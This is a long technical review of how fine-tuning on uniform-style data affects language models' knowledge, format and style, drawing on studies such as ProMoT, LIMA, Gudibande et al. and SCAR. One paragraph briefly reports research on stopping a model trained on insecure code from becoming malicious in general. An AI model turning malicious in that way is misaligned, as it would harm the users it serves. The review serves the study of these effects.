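Wang and colleagues studied much more extreme uniformity. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on the 2,490 training examples of the RTE dataset. Each example asks whether one sentence follows from another, and every answer is "True" or "False". During training, they also tested the model on trivia questions, with one example in the prompt to show the expected answer format.

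After 300 steps, or nearly eight passes through the data, 90% of the model's answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of these two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. Its score on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, fell from 17.58% to 0.15%.

"True" is a wrong answer to a question about a person or a place even if the model could have named them, so this result does not show an almost total loss of knowledge. On another entailment test with similar answers, the model's score rose from 46% to 73%.

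Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data to find out when the model learns the format. The model can still learn from shuffled labels to answer "True" or "False", but not which answer is right. The researchers then measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient on the shuffled data and the ordinary gradient, using parts of the model's last decoder layer. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was about 1 at the start of training, dropped sharply after step 300 and was about 0.2 at step 400.

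This is the most direct test of the first claim, and the figure of about 1 supports it. The figure of 0.2 is harder to interpret. Once the model always answers "True" or "False", it can learn nothing more from the shuffled data except the random labels. The gradient on that data then no longer points towards the format, so 0.2 doesn't estimate how much influence the format still has.

*Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) applies the same idea to individual tokens. The method pairs each input with the output from another example and fine-tunes a model on the mismatched pairs. It classifies tokens that still become easier to predict as boilerplate, and the rest as reasoning. This could help measure the influence of style within ordinary answers, which mix style and content.

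Wang and colleagues' remedy, ProMoT, trains in two stages. The first stage freezes the model's weights and trains only a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors placed before the input as if they were words. The second stage keeps the soft prompt in place but freezes it, and trains the model. Users keep the prompt for tasks in the training format and remove it for everything else.

The method relies on the shrinking residual. With the trained prompt in front, the model already assigns high probability to answering "True" or "False", so the format produces little gradient in the second stage. The weight changes should then mostly reflect which answer is right. The results below include several controls.

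| Training on RTE | RTE accuracy | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 17.58% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.1% | 0.15% |
| Standard, with a worked example before each input | 91.0% | 0.03% |
| Standard, with a fixed random soft prompt | 92.1% | 0.83% |
| Soft prompt and model trained together | 91.0% | 0.75% |
| ProMoT | 92.8% | 17.64% |

The ProMoT model learned the entailment task at least as well as the others, and its TriviaQA performance did not drop. So the harm to the model's trivia answers came from learning the format in its main weights, not from learning to judge entailment. The controls show that a prompt alone isn't enough and that the order of the two stages matters.

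The results were more mixed with a richer task, English–French translation. After standard fine-tuning, mT5 XXL's TriviaQA score fell to 0.03%, against 13.63% with ProMoT. Asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, the model with standard fine-tuning repeated the question over and over, each time followed by "Milwaukee, Wisconsin". The answer was right, but exact-match scoring gave no credit for it. ProMoT also raised the model's score for English–German translation from 3.97 to 15.52 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a reference translation. However, the score on a summarisation test still fell from 6.41 to 1.49. Using LoRA instead of a soft prompt in the first stage was much less effective, giving a TriviaQA score of about 5%.

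The collapse may also be partly specific to mT5. PaLM 8B is a decoder-only model, like most current small models, and the same translation training lowered its TriviaQA score from 44.69% to 37.09%. That drop is substantial but much smaller than a fall to zero. ProMoT raised the score to 42.11%.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 XXL on a mixture of entailment and translation. Training on either task alone had reduced its TriviaQA score to nearly zero, but after standard fine-tuning on both, the score was 15.76%. A model that has to produce "True" for some inputs and a French sentence for others must use the prompt to choose a format, which might be why it could still answer trivia questions. Its summarisation score still fell from 6.41 to 0.44. The mixture also added a second task as well as a second format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format variety.

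*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that the damage can depend on small details of the format. In one experiment, models first learned to answer MMLU questions with either the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" or the labels "Problem:" and "Result:". The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Using the other pair of labels for the mathematics removed the part of the damage that depended on context. In models already trained to follow instructions, fine-tuning in the format that a model followed more reliably generally did more harm to its instruction-following. This result fits poorly with the theory that an unfamiliar format causes the harm, although it concerns instruction-following rather than factual recall.

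New facts seem to be similarly tied to format. According to *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), retrieval depends on an internal state that the form of a request produces, and training on a fact creates this state only for the form used in training. A model can therefore learn a fact and still fail to give it when asked in another form.

### Putting the shared property in the prompt

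A soft prompt takes thousands of steps to train. If it only makes the features shared by all the examples more probable, an ordinary sentence might work instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call conditional fine-tuning. They put the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before each passage from 18 textbooks, and left it out when they used the model.

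In LLaMA 2 7B before any fine-tuning, the added sentence cut the length of the gradient from 1.93 to 1.13. If the part that it removed was at right angles to the rest, that part's share of the squared length was

$$1 - \frac{1.13^2}{1.93^2} \approx 0.66$$

or about two thirds. This fits the first claim well, at least for the start of training. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the length fell from 1.56 to 1.06.

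Adding the sentence also kept the fine-tuned models closer to the originals. After five passes through the textbooks, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the 7B model's predictions on C4 and the original's was 0.082 with standard fine-tuning and 0.036 with the added sentence. Zhang and colleagues checked that the model's topic prior had barely moved, but they did not measure its style prior. The sentence mentions a textbook as well as medicine, so it may have limited the change in the style prior too.

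The effect on knowledge was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 13 textbooks, one after another, and tested them with 500 questions on each subject. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a model's best accuracy on each earlier subject to its final accuracy. In the 7B model, the average drop was 2.5 points with standard fine-tuning, 2.3 with a sentence naming each textbook's subject, and 2.1 with a separate soft prompt for each textbook. Final accuracy across all subjects was 60.3%, 60.5% and 60.7%, respectively. On a second series of texts, from Wikipedia, news and the web, the method made no real difference to forgetting in the 13B model.

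The added sentence reduced the divergence on general text by more than half, but it reduced the forgetting of medical answers by about a twelfth, or a sixth with soft prompts. The figures come from different training runs, but the contrast is large. Most of the divergence that the method prevented seems to have had little to do with whether the model could answer questions. Zhang and colleagues do not present the method as a cure for forgetting, and they think over-adaptation to a corpus is probably only one of many causes.

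Surprisingly, the sentence didn't need to mean anything. A random string of letters and digits protected the model's predictions on C4 about as well. Before fine-tuning, the string made the word "CPU" more likely and the word "bone" less likely, and afterwards it did the reverse. The model had learned to associate the string with medical text, and it predicted medical words mainly when the string was present.

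Other studies found random prompts less useful. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a random soft prompt left the TriviaQA score below 1%. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the meaning of the prompt mattered a great deal. They rewrote answers to mathematics problems in Spanish and capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When prompted without that instruction, the fine-tuned model replied in English but still often in capitals. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model.

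In a related experiment, Tan and colleagues tried to stop a model that was learning to write insecure code from becoming malicious in general. Prompts that described the unwanted behaviour worked, but an arbitrary trigger string did not. Like Zhang and colleagues, they explain the successes by arguing that when a prompt makes a trait less surprising, there is less pressure on the model to change everywhere. The trigger string's failure suggests that a model doesn't always learn to connect a trait with whatever text precedes it. It is unclear why a model did learn such a connection with the medical textbooks, since the studies differ in their models, data and measures.

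Such contexts may also help simply because they give the model information, without a shared topic or style being involved. In *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications*, Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) put a context before each training document while adapting a Llama model for car sales. They did this because the loss is always highest at the start of a document, where the model has little to go on. They regard much of this loss as noise rather than a sign that the model lacks knowledge of the domain. The random string is a problem for this explanation because it contains no information about the document, but both effects could be at work when the context is meaningful.

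The mechanism by which a context keeps a model from learning a style can also keep it from learning facts. *New News* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on questions and answers about a piece of news teaches it almost nothing when the context already contains that news, an effect the paper calls "contextual shadowing". A useful context therefore has to reveal the style but not the content.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead proposes cancelling the style gradient when training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A judge model separates the pairs that differ in their facts from those that differ only in style. Training then reverses the preference in the style-only pairs and weights them so that the two groups' style gradients cancel. The paper proves, under some assumptions, that this leaves only the factual signal at the start of training. The proof doesn't cover later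 steps, but the pull of style should be strongest at the start.

### Narrow data with nothing new in it

PubMed abstracts, one-word answers and medical textbooks are all uniform, but they also differ from what the models would otherwise have written, so the experiments that used them can't separate the effect of uniformity from the effect of unfamiliarity. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* by using an artificial language. Its grammar lets each symbol expand into several equivalent sequences, much as a writer can choose between synonyms. They trained small models on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The fine-tuning data were therefore narrower than the original training data but contained no new rules.

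The models soon produced almost none of the missing expansions, which had made up half of their output. Their ability to interpret these expansions earlier in a sequence, and use them to predict what came next, lasted orders of magnitude longer. So narrow data can change what a model writes even when every form in the data is familiar, and this change comes well before any comparable loss of understanding.

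That understanding eventually decayed, apparently because of random differences between batches rather than the pull towards the narrower data. The time the output took to change was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the time before understanding decayed was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues had predicted this pattern for damage from random differences between batches, because random steps partly cancel and so take longer to move the weights a given distance.

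A further experiment removed a token from the loss once the model had made it sufficiently unlikely. Training then stopped lowering the probability of the missing expansions, but the model's internal representations of them decayed on the same schedule as before. If the same is true of style, the shared gradient explains why a model's writing style changes so quickly, but something else causes the slower erosion of its knowledge. A low learning rate would then protect especially well against that erosion, which fits the results on PubMed.

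Luo and colleagues found some similar evidence in real languages. They trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. In their experiment closest to ordinary style, they fine-tuned two small coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, on one of several equally valid ways of formatting code. In that experiment, the output changed faster than the representations only in some cases.

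## What models trained to imitate ChatGPT gained and lost

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested these claims. They found a drop in Natural Questions scores that seems to strongly support the style explanation, but another result in the same paper counts against that explanation.

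### A convincing style and a lower score

Gudibande and colleagues trained GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The requests varied widely, with an average BLEU overlap of only 8% between each request and the most similar other request in the dataset. All the answers came from ChatGPT, so the data had varied content but a single teacher's style, which is the case the style explanation covers.

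About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends. The researchers also measured how closely the models' style matched ChatGPT's after different amounts of training. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on the match.

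| Measure | Before | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

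The first 20 million tokens, or about 300 training steps, closed between half and all of the gap on every measure. As in the probing experiments, the models picked up the style early.

The models' knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, MMLU and a coding test, the models trained on the broad data scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower, however much of it they were given. Starting from a larger base model did help. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT's advantage came from its pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus could not make up the difference.

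ChatGPT can provide far more facts than those conversations contain, and a student model can't learn facts from answers that don't include them. This explains the failure to learn without reference to style. The fall in the Natural Questions score is harder to explain, because a lack of new facts shouldn't erase old ones.

### Short answers raised the score

The same researchers also built a dataset aimed at Natural Questions. They started with ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, one of which asks for the name of the bird in *The Lion King* and gives the answer "Zazu". They showed ChatGPT five of these pairs at a time and asked it for similar pairs with answers of "just a few words", which produced 6,000 examples.

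| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short synthetic question-answer pairs | 22 | 27 |

Uniform style alone can't explain the fall in factual recall, because models trained on the short pairs improved. The pairs were at least as uniform in style as the conversations. One model wrote all of them to one template, and every answer was a brief phrase. The 7B model gained 5 points and the 13B model gained 7, which took the larger model more than halfway to ChatGPT's score of 31.

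The two datasets differ in several other ways, most obviously in the format of their answers. A model that specializes in one format could lose points under the exact-match scoring that Gudibande and colleagues used, especially if the prompt doesn't show what an answer should look like. The paper describes the test as having three worked examples in one place and none in another, so it's unclear whether the prompt did show this.

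Topic matters too. The synthetic pairs covered the same sort of Wikipedia entities as the test, while the conversations included a lot of coding, brainstorming and creative writing. The researchers emphasised this difference and found that imitation helped on tasks the training data covered heavily. But 6,000 short answers can supply only a small share of the facts needed for a broad trivia test. Much of the gain probably came from learning how to answer this type of question using facts LLaMA already had.

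The learning rate is a less certain cause. At 0.002, it was a hundred times the highest rate in Zhang and Wu's tests on biomedical abstracts, where MMLU scores fell noticeably. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Gudibande and colleagues also rescaled the gradients by the size of each weight. If the update preserves that rescaling, a weight of 0.02 would move by about 0.00004 in a full step.

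The amount of training may have mattered more than the nominal learning rate. The standard setup made one pass through the data in batches of 32 and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps. With 6,000 short examples, a run lasts at most 188 steps and ends before the rate reaches a fifth of its peak. A run on the full broad dataset lasts about 2,300 steps, more than half of them after the warm-up. If both runs used this setup, the model that improved also trained for far fewer steps and at much lower learning rates.

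Format mismatch seems the most likely main cause, because it can explain both the fall and the rise. Two more datasets would have tested this, one with long ChatGPT answers to Wikipedia questions and the other with short answers on unrelated topics. Checking the long answers for correctness, not just an exact match, would also have shown how much of the 7-point drop came from lost knowledge.

### Which words fine-tuning changes

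In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 and other models on several sets of instructions and answers, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then looked for damage in the answers by comparing each fine-tuned model with its base model token by token.

For this they used an existing method to measure token shifts. The fine-tuned model first answers a prompt, choosing its most probable token at every position. At each position, the base model then ranks the candidates for the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the fine-tuned model's choice ranks first, the token is "unshifted", because the base model would have chosen the same token. A choice that ranks second or third is "marginal", and anything lower is "shifted". The researchers also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two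 models' predictions.

With LoRA, the divergence was high in the first 5% of each sentence's tokens and then dropped sharply. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning changed all kinds of tokens and spread the changes more evenly through the sentence. Larger models shifted less under both methods.

The LoRA result is consistent with style extending past the openings of sentences. Once the opening has revealed the style, the base model tends to continue in it too, so the method counts those later tokens as unshifted. A change in the style prior should produce this pattern.

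GPT-4 Turbo then graded the answers to 800 prompts for factuality on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the scores for LLaMA 2 7B:

| Training examples | Who wrote the answers | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 | One OpenAI model | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| LIMA, 1,000 | People, in a consistent style | 2.94 | 2.32 |
| Dolly, 15,000 | Thousands of Databricks employees | 3.02 | 2.38 |
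| Tulu, 50,000 | Many sources, human and synthetic | 3.67 | 2.45 |
| Tulu, 326,000 | Many sources, human and synthetic | 3.72 | 3.35 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model fine-tuned with LoRA still relies on its pretrained knowledge to answer, while full fine-tuning degrades that knowledge. But the fully fine-tuned models also scored lower on Dolly, a dataset written by thousands of people, so the problem is not specific to text in one style.

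Mixing sources did not consistently help either. With about 50,000 examples, full fine-tuning on Tulu gave a better factuality score than full fine-tuning on Alpaca. With 25,000 examples the scores were nearly equal, at 2.47 and 2.46, and with 1,000 Alpaca scored higher, at 2.46 against 2.13. The much better result with 326,000 Tulu examples may therefore be due more to the quantity of data than to its variety.

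The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods, a weakness that Liu, Wang and Zhang later identified in similar studies. That rate was clearly unsuitable for full fine-tuning of some models. Mistral 7B scored 4.29 for factuality after LoRA training on Alpaca but 1.20 after full fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, it scored 3.45 with LoRA and 1.27 with full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned versions also scored below 2 for clarity, so the training seems to have damaged them generally. A lower rate might have removed much of the difference between the methods.

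### Answers borrowed from the training data

The same study gives a more specific account of how fine-tuning produces false statements. The researchers took the words in a fully fine-tuned model's answers that began with a shifted token and searched for them in the training data. They found 81.2% of these words, compared with 66.7% of those that began with a marginal token. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary words the same search would find, since the 52,000 answers in the training data contain most of the common words in English.

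The evidence from errors is better. Four experts marked false or useless phrases in the answers, and about 72% of these phrases occurred in the training data. The experts then looked for training examples that could have been the source, and attributed 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to an example about a similar concept, but only 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. When asked what causes the northern lights, one model described good places to see them, because a training answer had done so. Another model answered a question about the longest and shortest English words partly with material about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

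Ghosh and colleagues call these links causal, which is stronger than their evidence allows. The experts judged the links by reading, and the researchers did not retrain the model without the suspected examples. They did reword some questions to remove the shared concept, which fixed the answer in some cases but not others.

Still, the pattern matches the spillover between answers that Ren and Sutherland suggested. These examples overlap in subject matter, so giving each training answer a different style might not prevent the spillover. The model may also still have the correct fact but produce a more recently trained phrase instead.

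A teacher's style can also cause errors by requiring more facts than the student has. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers from an average of about 2,500 tokens to about 520. LLaMA 2 7B fine-tuned on the shortened versions wrote answers of about 540 tokens, compared with 1,160 after full fine-tuning on the originals.

The models' explanations of probability show the difference. The model trained on long answers wrote that the Greek letter π usually denotes probability, and later gave a formula for investment returns that added the "Probability of Ruin" to the rate of return. The model trained on short answers described probability as a measure of how likely something is, and added very little.

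The model trained on the shortened data scored 3.16 for factuality. Models trained on the original answers scored 2.94 with LoRA and 2.32 with full fine-tuning. The paper's text describes the shortened-data model as fully fine-tuned, but its results table labels it as LoRA, so the improvement is either 0.84 or 0.22 points. Shorter answers also contain fewer statements that could be wrong, so the score can rise even if the model knows no more than before.

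This is good evidence that style can make a model less truthful, but it doesn't support the uniformity explanation, because the shortened answers were also uniform. The styles differed in how much detail they required, and a student can fail to meet that requirement without forgetting anything. Gudibande and colleagues raise a similar worry, that copying a better-informed model trains a student to guess.

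### The verdict since 2025

Plain fine-tuning can sometimes match knowledge distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compared the two methods on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Distillation had a clear advantage when data was scarce, especially in the smaller models, but the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. With 939,000 examples, plain fine-tuning of the 8B model matched distillation or slightly beat it in some cases. These results show a less sharp contrast than *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) does. That paper repeats a strong form of the 2023 paper's verdict that imitation is a "false promise". It holds that fine-tuning adjusts a model's style without giving it new knowledge, and recommends distillation instead.

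Later work has weakened this verdict most for reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter model R1 to write long worked solutions, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the 7B version scored higher on a mathematics benchmark than a 7B model trained directly with reinforcement learning. Like the imitation of ChatGPT, this was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one teacher's text, but a worked solution shows the skill it is meant to teach, while a chat answer shows only a few of the facts behind it.

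Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from training on long reasoning or on solutions from larger teachers. They did better when trained on a mix of long and short solutions, or of solutions from larger and smaller teachers.

Gudibande and colleagues also expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit for the student. Students in recent work have passed that limit, though not by plain imitation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies better probabilities at each token. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that, after a modified form of this training, an 8B student averaged 76.11% on six tasks, compared with 73.82% for its 30B teacher. The standard form left the student below the teacher.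 *Dr. OPD* (2026) likewise found a substantial gap between a 1.7B student and the 4B teacher it simply mimicked.

The earlier conclusion holds up better for facts, and the reasons for it are now clearer. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) taught teacher models either new facts or a new reasoning skill, then measured how much students with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters learned from them. The facts were tables of random digits, so students could not infer them from a rule. After standard on-policy distillation, students applied the skill to unfamiliar problem structures with 79.1% accuracy, but correctly answered only 13.1% of direct questions about the new facts.

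The cause was the loss function. The standard method uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each token by the student's own probability for it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001. The gradient that raises the right token's score is then about 0.01, compared with about 0.99 under the forward divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities. The reverse divergence therefore does almost nothing to teach the student a fact to which it assigns a very low probability.

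When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, accuracy on the new facts rose from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. The results were almost the same when the teacher, rather than the student, generated the training text. All of this text followed one rigid format, so a small model can learn facts from uniform data, at least in an artificial task.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's sampled answers minimises the forward divergence on average, so the imitation models of 2023 were already trained with the better loss for learning facts. But their training text did not contain the facts that the benchmarks tested.

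A closer match to the old complaint comes from a larger model. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the meanings of medical codes. The version trained on R1's solutions scored 37.5%, against 48.2% for a reasoning version of the same model. The researchers examined 40 of its wrong answers and found that 80% copied the style of self-correction, with words such as "wait", but never really departed from the first guess. Even so, this version scored well above the base model's 22.1%, so on this test the imitation had not caused a net loss.

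Distillation can also hold back factual recall when style plays no part. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. One version was trained only to predict the next token, and others were also trained to match a teacher model's probabilities. All versions read the same text, but the distilled ones ended up better at reasoning and worse at factual recall.

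The researchers trace this to the teacher's uncertainty. The student had already learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those it was least confident about. On the remaining facts, the teacher spread its probability over many answers, and the push towards the correct one was only about half as strong as in ordinary training. When He and colleagues used the teacher only where it was confident, and the original text elsewhere, most of the loss in factual recall disappeared.

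## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the success of uniform data

The short question-answer pairs that raised LLaMA's trivia scores are one example of uniform data helping a model. Several groups also deliberately made their training answers more alike and got better models, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the style explanation.

The usual explanation for this success is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

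The hypothesis suggests two predictions about uniform data. If fine-tuning only selects a format, the model's knowledge should survive it. If fine-tuning only teaches a format, more data in that format should teach the model nothing else once it has learned the format. The second prediction partly agrees with the style explanation, which also implies that a student learns little except style from uniform data. The hypothesis and the style explanation differ on whether the student also loses knowledge.

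The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't strictly imply that a model's knowledge survives fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could still damage what the model learned in pretraining. But the view that knowledge survives is common. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mainly changes stylistic tokens and doesn't alter where a model stores facts, while forcing in new knowledge at this stage makes hallucination worse.

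### A thousand similar answers

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, choosing varied prompts but answers in a similar style. Three quarters came from community websites. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and changed the opening "This article" in wikiHow articles to "The following answer". They wrote another 200 answers themselves, many of which acknowledge the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, this consistent format generally improved the model.

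On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers as equal to GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of another LLaMA 65B model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. The model probably had most of this ability already, since 30 examples are hardly enough to teach it to converse from scratch.

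These results support the claim that a model's abilities come mostly from pretraining. They provide little evidence about whether knowledge survives fine-tuning, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare the model's factual knowledge before and after.

The training was also very light. One pass through 1,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 31 steps, and the researchers chose models from between the fifth and tenth passes, which is roughly 160 to 310 steps. The learning rate started at 0.00001. Zhang and Wu's 7B model lost 1.6 points on MMLU at that rate, but over about 15,600 steps. A model could therefore keep its knowledge through LIMA's training and still lose some of it when trained on a dataset 50 times larger in the same style.

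Zhou and colleagues ran further experiments on LLaMA 7B, using at least 2,000 examples because smaller sets gave less stable results. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, though the experiment can't separate their effects. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no difference to the grade.

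That plateau fits the prediction that more data in one format adds nothing, at least to helpfulness as ChatGPT judged it. It isn't evidence of harm, but these grades could easily fail to reflect a loss of factual knowledge.

As training went on, the LIMA model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, but so did ChatGPT's grades for the answers the model wrote. A rising held-out loss is normally a sign of overfitting. Here it accompanied better answers, which is another reason not to treat a higher loss as proof that a model has lost knowledge.

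LIMA's success may also depend on the size of the model. Many of its training answers are long and detailed, and a 65B model has learned more of the facts that such answers require than a smaller one has. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, LLaMA 2 7B's answers were more factual after training on shortened versions of the same data.

### When consistency helps

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, studied what kinds of consistency make fine-tuning data more effective. They identified two.

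Linguistic form covers function words, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. One measure of it is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. If this ratio varies little from answer to answer, the dataset is uniform in that respect.

Instructional surprisal is how unexpected an answer is, given the question. Li and colleagues estimated it with the perplexity that Llama-3-8B assigns to the answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an answer the model predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1. When asked about sorting algorithms, for example, GPT-3.5 consistently suggests common ones such as merge sort, while people sometimes suggest unusual ones such as Stooge sort. This difference is more in content than in style. Li and colleagues also found that features of an answer's meaning predicted its perplexity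 much better than features of its form.

To separate the two kinds of consistency, the researchers prepared three versions of the answer to each question: one written by a person, one in which a chat model reworded the human answer while keeping its meaning, and one the chat model wrote without seeing the human answer. They removed questions where rewording had changed the perplexity too much, which left 944 coding questions from Stack Exchange and 407 prompts from LIMA.

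CodeLlama-7B was trained on the coding answers and Llama-3-8B on the LIMA answers, both with LoRA. Pass@1 is the percentage of programming problems a model solves on the first attempt, averaged over four languages. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to GPT-4's. GPT-4 rated the correctness of the coding answers used for training.

| Training answers | Variation in type-token ratio (coding) | Correctness (coding) | Pass@1 | Win rate |
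|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.2 | 3.70 | 26.56% | 1.93% |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 8.2 | 3.70 | 29.82% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 3.45 | 31.00% | 5.67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.5 | 2.71 | 30.89% | 6.25% |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.9 | 1.70 | 26.42% | 6.22% |

The rewritten answers come closest to a fair test of uniform style because they keep the original content, and they improved both scores. GPT-3.5's own answers, which were also more predictable, improved the scores further. This is strong evidence that uniform style does not generally make fine-tuning data worse.

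Consistency did not make up for very poor content. Llama 2 13B's coding answers were uniform but often wrong, and the model trained on them did no better than the one trained on human answers. It also did no worse, which is surprising because GPT-4 had rated the human answers more than twice as high for correctness.

The benefit of uniform form was smaller with more data. When Li and colleagues used 10,000 coding questions without the filter, models trained on human answers had a Pass@1 of 31.65%, and those trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites had 31.66%. The models trained on rewrites still led by about two points when given ten attempts at each problem. This may be because a uniform format is quicker to learn, which matters most when there are few examples.

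Familiarity may also explain some of the gains. On the LIMA prompts, Llama-3-8B had an average perplexity of 4.42 on the human answers, 4.02 on the rewrites and 2.51 on GPT-3.5's own answers. In coding, the averages were all close to 1.8, so familiarity measured this way explains less of the gains there.

Before any fine-tuning, CodeLlama-7B had a Pass@1 of 29.98% in Python on a public leaderboard. It scored 23.45% after training on the 944 human answers, but 33.00% after training on GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions. Li and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the small size of the dataset. But the GPT-3.5 dataset was just as small, so size alone can't explain the difference. If the leaderboard's test conditions were similar to the study's, training on the varied human answers damaged the model's existing ability in Python, while training on the uniform GPT-3.5 answers did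 not.

Li and colleagues also trained a program to select the most consistent examples from large mixed datasets. OLMo-7B had a win rate of 3.86% after training on a mixture of 320,000 examples, and 5.64% after training on 5,000 selected examples. When GPT-3.5 had written all the answers, selecting for consistency gave only small improvements over other methods, presumably because there was little variation to remove.

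All these measure coding and preference, not retained knowledge. An appendix does include MMLU scores, which were much lower for models trained on the consistent subsets, probably because those models no longer answered in the expected form rather than because they had lost knowledge. OLMo-7B scored 38.6% after training on the full mixture but between 25% and 27%, close to guessing, after training on the subsets. The researchers scored MMLU by matching the text of the model's output. On ARC-Challenge, where they compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead, the full mixture gave 39.4% and the subsets gave 39.1% to 41.0%.

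Llama-3-8B showed the reverse pattern on synthetic data from several sources. It scored 40.0% on MMLU after training on all 10,000 examples and 54.6% after training on the 2,500 most consistent ones, but its ARC-Challenge score was 55.7% with the full set and 49.4% with the subset. The six-point difference on ARC-Challenge fits the claim that uniform data harm knowledge, but the subset was also much smaller, and the appendix gives no scores for the model before fine-tuning.

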